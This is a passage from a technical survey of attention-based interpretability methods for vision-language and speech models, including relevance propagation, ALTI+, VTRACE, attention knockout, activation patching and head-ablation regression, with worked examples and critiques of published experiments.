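Here $\nabla A^h$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the head's attention weights, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The method then goes through the layers in order and updates up to four relevance maps. $R^{tt}$ records how much each text token depends on each text token, and $R^{ti}$ how much each text token depends on each image token. For image tokens, $R^{ii}$ records dependence on each image token and $R^{it}$ dependence on each text token. At the start, every token depends only on itself, so $R^{tt}$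 and $R^{ii}$ are identity matrices and the other two maps are zero.

When text tokens attend to one another, the updates are

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti} .$$

The second update is needed because text tokens also exchange whatever they have read from the image. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^\top \bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it} .$$

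The factor $\bar{R}^{ii}$ corrects for context mixing by passing relevance from the encoder's image vectors back to the original image tokens. The transposed factor also assigns relevance to a text token for what other text tokens take from the image, in proportion to how much of that token they contain. The last update covers text information that has travelled into the image vectors and back. The bars indicate normalisation, which is needed because gradients are often small and the raw maps would understate mixing. The method subtracts the initial identity from each map, rescales each row of the remainder to sum to 1, and adds the identity back.

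A model such as LXMERT, in which each modality attends to the other, needs all of these rules, plus the same rules with the modalities swapped. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder doesn't attend to the text, so $R^{it}$ doesn't exist and the last update isn't needed. A model with shared self-attention needs only the first rule and one map for the whole sequence. In each case, the analyst reads off the row for the token that produces the output.

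The dog example shows the effect of setting negative products to zero. It assumes a gradient of (1, 0), ignores mixing among the text tokens, and gives the encoder's normalised relevance the same values as the attention weights in the rollout example.

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Average after clipping | After the encoder step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
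| B (grass) | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.07 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.13 |

As before, clipping turns the grass's negative contribution into a small positive one. The encoder step then adds a share of the dog's relevance to the grass, which ends up with almost a quarter of the total. Clipping after averaging across heads would have given the grass 0 at the cross-attention layer, so clipping within each head also hides cancellation between heads.

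### Testing a ranking by removing tokens

A sensible-looking heat map may not match what the model relies on. Researchers commonly check this with a deletion test, removing input tokens from the highest-ranked to the lowest and recording how quickly the output gets worse. In an insertion test, they start with all the tokens removed and restore the highest-ranked first. They summarise each test by the area under the curve of output quality. A good ranking gives a small area in deletion, because quality falls early, and a large area in insertion.

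Chefer and colleagues ran deletion tests on LXMERT with 10,000 questions about images. They also removed tokens in the reverse order, where a good ranking should keep accuracy high for as long as possible. Both tests removed tokens from one modality at a time. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve.

| Method | Image, highest first (lower is better) | Image, lowest first (higher is better) | Text, highest first (lower is better) | Text, lowest first (higher is better) |
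|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance rules | 51.1 | 63.2 | 21.6 | 48.7 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 54.2 | 61.3 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| Rollout | 57.2 | 58.6 | 39.3 | 32.1 |

The relevance rules did best in every column, although their lead over plain attention weights was modest for images. Rollout had almost no success ranking the image regions, and it ranked the text tokens roughly backwards, since removing its top-ranked words lowered accuracy less than removing its bottom-ranked ones. Accuracy never fell to zero, because a model can often guess the answer from the question alone.

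Chefer and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. When each update replaced the earlier map instead of adding to it, both image tests gave 60.4, so the order in which regions were removed made no difference to the score. Leaving out the self-attention factors in the cross-attention rule, which correct for context mixing, had little effect. The score for removing the top image regions first improved slightly, from 51.1 to 50.6, while the score for the reverse order worsened from 63.2 to 62.2. The researchers attribute the small effect to LXMERT's input, which has only 36 image regions that a detector has already selected.

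The correction helped more in DETR, an object detector with an encoder and a decoder. The researchers turned its heat maps into outlines of the detected objects and compared them with human-drawn outlines in 5,000 photographs. Average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the outlines match, was 13.1 with the full rules, 11.5 without the self-attention factors, 5.6 with attention weights and 0.1 with rollout. The matching threshold was lenient because heat maps make ragged outlines. The scores measure whether relevance covers the object, which may not be what the detector relied on. If a detector recognised a bus from its wheels, a heat map that correctly highlighted only the wheels could score poorly.

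### Separating the source from the text already written

A translation or speech model predicts each word from both the source and the words it has already generated. A fluent translation can depend mostly on the generated words. Ferrando and colleagues developed ALTI+ to measure both influences in encoder-decoder models. Like rollout, ALTI+ multiplies matrices from layer to layer, but it uses distance-based contribution scores instead of attention weights. It also measures the residual connection's share in each layer instead of fixing it at one half.

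In each decoder layer, ALTI+ divides the output of the cross-attention block between the encoder's vectors and the incoming text vector. It then divides the text vector's share among the words written so far, using the scores for the layer's self-attention. Let $E$ be the encoder's matrix of shares, $C_{\text{src}}^l$ the scores for the encoder vectors in layer $l$, and $C_{\text{txt}}^l$ the scores for the text vectors. The contributions of the source tokens are then

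$$R^1 = C_{\text{src}}^1 E, \qquad R^l = C_{\text{txt}}^l R^{l-1} + C_{\text{src}}^l E .$$

The first term of the second formula is the source contribution already in the text vectors from earlier layers, and the second term is the source contribution added in this layer. Multiplying the $C_{\text{txt}}$ matrices alone gives the contributions of the text already written. The source and text contributions to each new vector add up to 1.

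Suppose that every cross-attention block takes 30 percent of its output from the source and 70 percent from the text. The source's share is 30 percent after one layer, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3, or 51 percent, after two, and 88 percent after six. An analyst who looked only at the last layer would conclude that the model relied mainly on the text.

Ferrando and colleagues used these scores to study the end-of-sentence marker, an attention sink in translation models. In nearly every layer, the more attention a position gave to this marker, the larger the residual connection's share of the contributions. The marker thus seems to let the model avoid using the source when the text it has already generated is enough.

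They also induced hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source, by inserting a marker for an unknown word into the text already written. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from at least 20 to 3 or less. The source's contribution dropped sharply in these cases, though the inserted marker may account for some of the drop because the comparison was with unperturbed sentences. The source's contribution was also much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The researchers suggest that the model's output becomes disconnected from the source, as it does in hallucinations, when the model translates into languages for which it had little training data, but they say this needs further work.

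ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward layers and stops at the decoder's last vector without calculating logits, so it can show that a source word influenced that vector, but not whether the word favoured one translation over another. The evidence for the full chain is also indirect. The word alignment test covered only the cross-attention scores of a single layer, and the researchers didn't remove source words to check the final rankings.

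### Summing over every path with VTRACE

Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives image information more routes to the answer. An image patch may affect an early word in the reasoning, which affects a later word, and so on. Yuan and colleagues published VTRACE in September 2026 to trace such routes in models where image and text share self-attention. In one of their examples, the important evidence was a police officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th among 176 patches by direct contribution to the answer, 51st when following only the strongest path, and second when summing over all paths.

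For each head and layer, VTRACE first subtracts the average output-projected value of all image tokens from that of each image token. It does the same for the question tokens. For the image, this leaves what distinguishes each patch from the others. In the dog example, the three values in head 1 are 4, 1 and 0.1, with an average of 1.7, so they become 2.3, −0.7 and −1.6. The subtraction also removes information that every patch carries equally. If all the patches in a photograph of nothing but grass had the same value, each would score zero.

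The next step projects each remaining vector onto the update that the attention layer makes to the receiving token. With $\tilde{u}_j^{l,h}$ for the output-projected value after subtraction and $\Delta_i^l$ for the update, the direct score of source token $j$ for receiving token $i$ is

$$W_{ji} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\Big[\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{l,h}\; \tilde{u}_j^{l,h} \cdot \Delta_i^l\Big]_+}{\lVert \Delta_i^l \rVert} .$$

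The subscript $+$ means that negative results are set to zero. Unlike the rules of Chefer and colleagues, VTRACE adds the heads together before this step, so contributions from different heads can cancel. If we treat the dog example as a single layer with only image tokens, the scores are 0.11 for the dog, 0.32 for the grass and 0 for the background. The grass ranks first because, as with other projection scores, the layer's update need not point towards the answer.

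A token can read only from earlier tokens, so all the nonzero entries of $W$ lie above the diagonal. VTRACE divides the matrix by its largest entry to get $\hat{W}$ and sums over paths of every length:

$$R = \gamma\hat{W} + \gamma^2\hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3\hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma\hat{W})^{-1} - I .$$

The entries of $\hat{W}^2$ cover paths with one intermediate token, those of $\hat{W}^3$ paths with two, and so on. No path can have more steps than there are tokens, so the series ends and the formula on the right is exact. The factor $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of longer paths, but the researchers set it to 1. Suppose a patch has a direct score of 0.1 for the answer and 0.5 for a word in the reasoning, and that word has a score of 1 for the answer. The patch's total score for the answer is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, of which 0.5 is indirect.

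To get one score per token, VTRACE adds up the paths from that token to the selected output and multiplies the total by 1 plus the sum of all paths arriving at the token. A patch's score therefore also reflects information it relays from earlier patches, which makes the map less precise about where the information originated. The trace starts at the image tokens that enter the language model, so it doesn't correct for mixing inside the image encoder.

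Finally, VTRACE rescales the image scores so that image and question tokens can share one ranking. It masks the image alone, the question alone, and then both, and measures how much the log-probability of the response falls each time. If it falls by 3, 5 and 7, the image gets the average of its effect alone (3) and its effect when the question is already masked (7 − 5 = 2), which is 2.5. By the same calculation, the question gets 4.5. If the image scores add up to 2 and the question scores to 18, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 5, giving totals of 10 and 18, the same ratio as 2.5 to 4.5. This rescaling doesn't change the order within each modality.

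### VTRACE against seven baselines

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six sets of visual reasoning questions. They compared it with rollout and six other methods, which were based on gradients, token replacement, or paths through the model. Each method ranked the same tokens for the same written response. They then blurred image patches or replaced question tokens with padding, and measured the likelihood of the original response. Because they ran the image encoder again on each blurred image, the test covers the original image regions even though the trace doesn't reach them.

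In tests that altered only the image, VTRACE's insertion score was on average 6.8 percent higher than that of the best baseline for each benchmark, and its deletion score was 9.3 percent lower. When the tests altered image and question tokens together, its insertion score was 7.1 percent higher and its deletion score 18.0 percent lower. VTRACE also did best in nearly all the tests on smaller Qwen and InternVL models. One exception was a set of puzzles with InternVL3.5-8B, where rollout had a slightly higher image insertion score, 0.622 against 0.617.

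Leaving out one step at a time shows where the gains come from:

| Version of VTRACE | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Direct scores only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling the image | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

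Most of the improvement comes from summing over paths. Direct scores assigned only 0.7 percent of the answer's credit to the image, compared with 6.2 percent for paths of up to eight steps and 8.5 percent for all paths. Summing over paths also improved one of the baselines. Rescaling has only a small effect, and it has an advantage in the joint test because it uses drops in the likelihood of the same response that the test measures.

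Rollout did much better here than in the LXMERT tests. Its image insertion score, averaged over the six benchmarks, was 0.584, almost the same as the 0.585 of the two strongest baselines, but its deletion score was clearly worse than theirs. This suggests that linking layers and tokens is valuable even with crude scores. It also means that a method's rank in one test does little to predict its rank with other models or other ways of removing tokens.

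The scoring favours methods that don't assign negative scores. Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so a token that strongly opposes the response ranks near the top. Removing it should raise the likelihood, but the deletion curve can only stay level or fall, because they use the lowest value reached so far. A baseline that correctly identifies opposing tokens can therefore score worse than one that ignores them.

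The results also cover the whole response, including the reasoning, and the earlier words are held fixed while the input changes. A patch can score well by supporting a description early in the response without affecting the final answer.

### What layer averages and missing signs conceal

VTRACE averages its scores over layers before it sums over paths, so it loses the order of the layers. Suppose a word in the reasoning attends to an image patch in layer 5, and the answer position attends to that word in layer 20. Image information can reach the answer position by this route. If the two layers are swapped, it can't, because the word's vector doesn't yet contain the information in layer 5. VTRACE gives both routes the same score. In the second case, the patch could still matter by changing which word the model writes next, but VTRACE's matrix doesn't distinguish this possibility from the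 impossible route. Rollout and ALTI+ avoid this error by multiplying the layers' matrices in order.

The average also hides cancellation between layers. If a patch alone produces an update of (1, 0) in one layer and (−1, 0) in another, the two updates cancel. But its contribution points the same way as the update in each layer, so, leaving aside the subtraction of averages, it scores 1 in both layers and 1 on average. Keeping the negative terms would not help, because both terms are positive. The sign in VTRACE shows whether a token's contribution points the same way as the layer's update, not whether it supports the answer.

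Clipping negative terms also hides when a token weakened an update that other tokens produced. Restoring the signs before summing over paths would give a positive score to a path with two negative steps, even though opposing two separate updates doesn't amount to supporting the answer. Yuan and colleagues did not ablate layer averaging or clipping, so it is unknown how much information each loses in practice. For a question such as why the model answered "dog" and not "cat", it is safer to use VTRACE to find candidate patches and then measure each patch's effect on the logit difference.

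### Attention weights in speech models

In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) examined context mixing in models with separate cross-attention layers. Developers often use these models' attention weights to estimate when each word occurs in a recording. The researchers tested a 125-million-parameter model that transcribes English, and two models with 474 and 878 million parameters that transcribe and translate English and Italian. They used recordings from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

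For each word the model wrote, they measured how much each part of the recording mattered by altering the spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. They grouped its points into small clusters, then set random clusters to zero 20,000 times and recorded how much the next-word probabilities changed. This produced an input saliency map. They made a second map by setting random encoder output vectors to zero, which bypasses the encoder's mixing. They then correlated each map with the cross-attention weights over all words and time steps. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

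In the English transcription model, the attention weights of single heads correlated with input saliency at between −0.02 and 0.52. Averaging over heads gave a correlation of 0.11 in the first layer and 0.59 in the last. Averaging over all heads and layers gave 0.58 with input saliency and 0.75 with saliency over the encoder's output. For the larger models, the corresponding averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 for the input and from 0.52 to 0.72 for the encoder's output. Attention weights therefore match what the decoder takes from the encoder better than they match the original sound, as one would expect if the encoder mixes information over time. The difference is only a rough measure of mixing because the two saliency maps were also computed differently.

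Papi and colleagues interpret these correlations as shares, and conclude that attention accounts for about half of the input's relevance and at best 52 to 75 percent of the relevance of the encoder's output. But it is the square of a correlation that gives the proportion of variance a linear fit would explain, which is 0.33 for a correlation of 0.58 and 0.57 for one of 0.75. Even the square describes only how much two maps vary together, not how much of the model's behaviour one of them explains, so the "half" in the paper's title is not a measured quantity.

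A deletion test on the same transcription model gives more direct evidence. The researchers replaced the most important parts of the recording with zeros in steps of 5 percent and measured the word error rate, so a higher score is better. Cross-attention scored 41.2. The input saliency map scored 91.3 at full resolution and 52.9 when reduced to one value per time step, as in an attention map. Most of the difference between 41.2 and 91.3 therefore comes from losing detail about frequency, which no map with one value per time step can show. The remaining 11.7 points are the fairer measure of what attention weights miss, but even this comparison favours the saliency map, because both the map and the test depend on setting parts of the spectrogram to zero.

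The saliency maps took about 27 hours to compute for the smallest model, while transcribing the test set and extracting the attention weights took about two and a half minutes. Contribution vectors would take little more computation than the weights, but Papi and colleagues didn't test them, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from ignoring the values. Comparing scores from the contribution vectors with the same encoder-output saliency map would help to measure this. The match still wouldn't be perfect, since setting an encoder vector to zero also changes the attention weights.

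## Testing heads and tokens by intervention

Contribution vectors, gradients and relevance maps all describe a single run of the model. To test whether the answer depends on a patch or a head, an experimenter can change something inside the model, run the remaining layers and compare the new answer with the old one. Deletion and insertion tests change the input instead, but blurring one patch also alters its neighbours' vectors in the image encoder. Interventions inside the attention layers leave the encoder's output unchanged and can target a single head, layer or link between two tokens.

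### Five interventions on one background token

The basic procedures are zeroing a contribution, attention knockout, mean ablation and activation patching. They give very different results when applied to the background token in the dog photograph, even if nothing follows the layer. Before any intervention, the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" is 0.32.

Zeroing a token's contribution subtracts its contribution vector from the layer's output and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The background adds 0.07 to the score, so zeroing its contribution reduces the score to 0.25.

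Attention knockout stops the text position from attending to the token. The experimenter adds −∞ to the token's attention score before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero and the other weights grow to sum to 1. Head 1's effect rises from 0.97 to 3.00 because the background's weight shifts to the dog and the grass. Head 2's effect changes only from −0.65 to −0.72 because the background had little weight there. Together, these changes raise the score to 2.28.

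Mean ablation replaces a quantity with its average over many inputs. Suppose the background's value averages 0.5 in head 1 and 0.2 in head 2 over a large set of photographs. Using these values with the existing attention weights gives a score of 0.59. Replacing the key as well changes the weights. In head 1, the exponentials for the dog, the grass and the background are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 7. If the average key lowered the background's 7 to 3 and left head 2's weights alone, the score would be 1.09.

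Activation patching copies a quantity from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a second photograph shows a cat on the same grass in front of the same background. If we ignore context mixing, the background token is identical in both runs, so copying it across changes nothing.

| Intervention on the background | "Dog" minus "cat" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | |
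| Zero its contribution | 0.25 | What did it add, given these attention weights? |
| Mask it before the softmax | 2.28 | What would the layer write if the text couldn't read it? |
| Replace its value with the average | 0.59 | What did its content add, compared with a typical background? |
| Replace its key and value with the averages | 1.09 | What would the layer write with a typical background in its place? |
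| Copy it from the cat photograph | 0.32 | Does it help distinguish the two photographs? |

The background appears to support "dog" slightly under zeroing but to suppress "dog" under masking. Both results are correct, so a claim about the effect of "removing" a token means little unless the procedure is specified.

The same is true of heads. Suppose the cat photograph differs only in the animal's value in head 1, which is −3 instead of 4. Head 1 then adds −0.43 to the score and head 2 still adds −0.65, for a total of −1.08. Copying head 1's output from the dog run into the cat run restores the dog run's score of 0.32. Copying head 2's output doesn't change the score, because that output is the same in both runs. Zeroing head 2 in the dog run, however, would raise the score from 0.32 to 0.97, so head 2 affects the score even though it carries no information about which animal is in the picture.

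### Masking a whole image

Knockout fails when an experimenter masks every source token in a separate cross-attention layer, because all the exponentials are then zero and the softmax divides zero by zero. Some code uses a large finite number such as −10⁹ instead of −∞, which avoids the error but doesn't block the image. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. With 32-bit numbers, rounding erases the differences between scores, so every patch gets the same weight and the text tokens receive an average over the whole image. An experimenter can safely block the image by replacing the layer's output with zeros or with its average over many images. Masking the whole prompt in an image generator causes the same problem.

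Masking the whole image in LLaVA causes no such error, because the text tokens remain in the softmax and take up the image's weight. In the earlier example of a shared softmax, the image had a quarter of the weight, so masking it raises every text weight, and therefore the text's contribution to the head's output, by a third. Any change in the answer therefore reflects both the loss of the image's contribution and the increase in the text's.

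### Noise and matched photographs in BLIP

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted activation patching from text models to BLIP. They describe the result as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They used questions about colour, such as the colour of an animal, because BLIP answered about 80 percent of these correctly. For each question, they ran the model once with the normal image vectors and once with the image vectors corrupted by noise. They then copied the vector at one text position in one layer from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

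$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. On average over 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder had much effect. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the image and the question separately until the last layer, or that the last layers might override earlier ones that also matter.

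The design favours late layers. Each cross-attention layer in the question encoder attends to the corrupted image again, so a clean vector restored after layer 3 still passes through eight more of these layers, while one restored after the last layer passes through none. The experiment therefore can't show that earlier layers don't use the image.

The noise also makes wrong answers hard to interpret. To corrupt an image, Palit and colleagues multiplied its 577 vectors by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, so multipliers such as −4 and 6 were common. No photograph produces such vectors, and the model's training included none like them. A wrong answer may therefore show that the later layers can't handle these vectors, rather than that the layers lack information. The researchers chose this noise level as a compromise between making recovery trivial and making it impossible,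 and wrote that its role was unclear.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs in one respect. For instance, they paired a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass and asked the model to choose between two answers. Other pairs differed in the state of an object, such as a modern and an ancient building, or in facial expression. In a parallel experiment, they kept the image and replaced both answer options with wrong ones from another question.

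Patching BLIP's feed-forward layers pointed to the middle of the network with matched photographs, but only to the last layer with noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this as support for their method, because studies of text models had also found the middle layers important. Agreement with an expectation is weak evidence. A better reason to prefer matched photographs is that both runs use images of a kind the model can process normally. Pairs made by editing one photograph with Stable Diffusion gave similar results. However, two natural photographs also differ in pose, lighting and background, and a patched vector can carry those differences too.

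They then patched individual cross-attention heads at the word for the correct answer. Three heads stood out across all the tasks, with effects more than two standard deviations above the average. The researchers assigned each head a function by looking at where it attends:

| BLIP head | Has a large effect when the change is in | Attention pattern | Function assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | The image or the text | Towards the named object, or the mouth for an emotion | Object detection |
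| Layer 5, head 3 | The image | Away from the object and towards a few uninformative patches; on faces, away from such patches | Object suppression; outlier suppression on faces |
| Layer 0, head 11 | The text | Evenly spread, avoiding the patches that attract most attention | Outlier suppression |

Patching is good evidence that these heads affect the answer, but not that they do so in the way the attention maps suggest. A head that attends mainly to uninformative patches could still get its effect from a small weight on a patch whose value vector is long after the output projection. Blocking only the patches that show the object from the layer 3 head would directly test whether it works by detecting the object. If it does, most of its effect should disappear. The finding is also limited because the researchers used only questions that BLIP had answered correctly. That was 16 percent of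 the puppy-and-goat questions, although they counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching heads at the answer word changed the average logit difference by at most 0.016, while patching them at "Assistant:", just before the answer, changed it by up to 0.4. Six or seven heads (the paper gives both numbers) mattered whether the image or the text was changed, and all of them appeared to spread attention away from outlier patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention links words to regions of the image, whereas LLaVA's self-attention doesn't. One model of each kind is weak evidence for that, and the conclusion again depends on attention maps.

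### Why removing one head may change nothing

Suppose two heads each add 1 to the score for "dog", and a later layer caps the score at 1. Removing either head from the intact model has no effect, because the other still brings the score to 1. Restoring either head in a model that lacks both raises the score from 0 to 1. An experimenter who only removed heads would conclude that neither matters, while one who only restored them would give each full credit. Later heads can also increase their output when an earlier one is missing, which researchers call self-repair.

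*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, describes this problem in models with a shared softmax. The researchers asked ten such models, from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families, to name the main object in a photograph in one word. For each model, they used 200 photographs whose main object it had named correctly. In four fifths of the LLaVA-1.5-7B cases, no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of the logit difference.

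That threshold is fairly high, because the model has 1,024 heads and an equal share would be about 0.1 percent. Single-head effects can also be easier to find with activation patching. In the counting study of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing one head's output with its output for a different number of dots had a measurable effect for 43 heads. This replacement adds evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one, so the other heads have to counteract the wrong evidence in addition to compensating for the missing evidence.

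### Regression on random sets of heads

Kim and colleagues removed many heads at once and used regression to separate their effects. For each photograph, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose 75 percent of the model's heads at random. In these heads, replace the keys and values of the image tokens with their averages over 100 other photographs, and recompute the attention.
2. Run the model and record the logit of the answer, minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. Rescale it so that it is 0 with every head ablated and 1 with none.
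3. Repeat this 10,000 times with different random sets.
4. Fit a linear formula to 80 percent of the runs and test it on the rest.

The formula is

$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n ,$$

where $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient $\theta_n$ is the head's estimated contribution, and $b$ is a constant.

The researchers chose averages over masking because zero is an arbitrary value that doesn't resemble real image tokens. They describe masking with −∞ as equivalent to setting the image's attention weights and values to zero, but masking also raises the text's attention weights. Replacing the image keys with average keys largely avoids that rise, because the image keeps roughly its usual share of the attention.

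Averaged tokens also have drawbacks, since no real photograph produces them and they retain whatever most photographs have in common. If most of the 100 photographs contained a person, the averaged tokens might still support answering "yes" to "Is there a person?", and the ablation would understate how much the model relies on the image. This is less of a problem when the task is to name the main object, because the answer varies from photograph to photograph.

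On the runs held out for testing, a simple sum explained between 77 percent (InternVL2.5-8B) and 92 percent (InternVL2.5-1B) of the variance in the answer's logit. The correlation between predicted and actual logits was at least 0.88 in every model.

These results apply to models with three quarters of their heads ablated. In the example with two redundant heads, the fitted formula gives each head a coefficient of 0.5 if all four combinations occur equally often. If the experimenter ablates each head 75 percent of the time, each coefficient rises to 0.75 because the other head is usually missing. The coefficients then add up to 1.5, although the two heads together can raise the score by only 1. The coefficients are therefore better for ranking heads than for measuring each head's share of the answer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the ranking was stable as long as they ablated more than half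 of the heads.

They tested the rankings in two ways. For faithfulness, they started with every head ablated and restored the highest-ranked heads until the score passed 0.8. For completeness, they started with the intact model and ablated the highest-ranked heads until the score fell below 0.2. In both tests, the regression needed fewer heads than random selection, image attention or single-head ablation. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because the tests apply the same kind of ablation to the same photographs used to estimate its coefficients. Still, the result held when the researchers varied both thresholds and when they used a second set of images that included sketches and clip art.

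Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap was wider in larger models. The two redundant heads show the same pattern, since restoring one recovers the answer but removing the answer requires ablating both. A short list of heads that can produce an answer may therefore omit many others that would also produce it. The method is also slow, taking about 0.8 GPU hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

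A head's importance, as measured by its coefficient, had no clear relation to the share of attention it gave to the image. Many early heads in the LLaVA models attended heavily to the image but hardly mattered. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every photograph, while others mattered only for certain kinds of object, and photographs of similar objects tended to depend on similar heads. Rewording the question in nine ways barely changed the coefficients, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.97 between the old and new values.

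### Which tokens receive and supply the information

Kim and colleagues then kept only the heads needed to pass the faithfulness threshold and blocked one text token at a time from receiving image information. The final colon mattered most, followed by pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" before it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting only these tokens receive image information preserved 98 percent of the remaining score. In InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the corresponding tokens preserved 82 percent, so other text tokens matter more in those models. The words of the question received little image information. The researchers suggest that the meaning of the question first moves to the last few tokens, which then collect the relevant information from the image.

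To find the source tokens, they repeated the regression in the LLaVA models, ablating random sets of image tokens instead of heads. Most of the important tokens lay on the main object, but only some of the object's tokens mattered, and a few background tokens mattered too. The encoder may have stored information about the whole image in these background tokens. This finding fits poorly with Golovanevsky and colleagues' claim that self-attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't link text to the relevant parts of the image. The heads they examined spread their attention widely, but the information that decides the answer comes largely from the object.

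Attention identified important tokens better than important heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention weights had a correlation of 0.70 with the token coefficients, although many heavily attended tokens were unimportant. This correlation overstates how well attention identifies important tokens, because the attention map in the comparison already weighted each head by its regression coefficient and each text token by its measured effect, and so couldn't be constructed from the raw weights alone.

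### Blocking whole layers in LLaVA

Knockout can also show in which layers information moves. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), blocked chosen links in every head at once, across a window of nine layers centred on each layer in turn. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question, with an average of 920 questions per type, and measured the relative change in the probability of the original answer. The results below are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers.

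| Blocked link | Depth of the effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens reading the image | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60 percent on average |
| Question tokens reading the image | Around layer 10 | About −21 percent on average in four types, less in the other two |
| Last position reading the question | Middle layers | Down by as much as 30 percent, depending on the type |
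| Last position reading the image | No clear peak | Negligible in most types |

Image information therefore reaches the answer mainly through the question tokens, so tracing only its direct flow from the image to the last position would miss most of it.

The researchers also separated the patches that show the objects named in the question from all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the drop around layer 10. They infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and later receive information about the relevant objects. The later stage is expected if the model locates the named objects, but the early one is harder to interpret. Masking with −∞ shifts the image's attention weight to the text, and the patches outside the objects may include attention sinks, so part of the early drop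 could come from inflated text contributions. Mean ablation of the same links would show how much.

This route differs from the one Kim and colleagues found, in which the question's own words received little information from the image. The tasks may explain the difference. Their question was "What is the main object in the image?", which doesn't name a specific object. Zhang and colleagues' questions named objects and often listed the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" A word such as "door" makes particular patches relevant at that word's position.

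### Newer results on depth and route

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile et al., 2026) combines knockout with a second intervention called layer skipping. Layer skipping stops the text tokens from attending to the image tokens in the chosen layers. It also copies the image tokens' vectors past those layers unchanged, so the image tokens don't interact with one another there either. The researchers measured average performance on six benchmarks, scaled so that 1 is the intact model's score and 0 is the model's score without the image.

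Skipping the first six layers left performance above 90 percent in LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B. Only skipping about half of the network reduced performance to the level of the model without an image. The five-layer windows that mattered most were around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision. Palacios and colleagues draw the same conclusion about intermediate layers from seven models in all, including the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, which has separate cross-attention layers.

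The small effect of the first six layers seems to contradict the 60 percent drop in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, partly because the experiments used different measures. If an answer's probability falls by 60 percent, from 0.9 to 0.36, and the rest is spread over many other words, the model still gives the same answer and its benchmark score doesn't change. The experiments also covered different layers. Zhang and colleagues' nine-layer window, centred on layer 4, extends to layer 8, where Palacios and colleagues found a large effect in LLaVA-7B. Zhang and colleagues also report that the early flow from patches outside the named objects is weaker in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA than in the larger one. Early layers therefore affect the model's confidence, but the evidence that they are needed for a correct answer is weak.

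In LLaVA-OneVision, stopping the text from reading the image in layers 6 to 12 had no effect, but skipping those layers for the image tokens did great damage. The image tokens must therefore be exchanging or transforming information there before the text reads them, although knockout alone would have made these layers look irrelevant to the image.

Palacios and colleagues also tested their conclusion by training only some layers of LLaVA-7B's language model on image questions. Training layers 6 to 16 gave 98.9 percent of the performance of full training, while training only the remaining layers, about twice as many, gave 93.7 percent. This supports the importance of the intermediate layers without the unnatural internal states that ablation creates. But the experiment shows where training helps most, which may not be exactly where a trained model takes information from the image.

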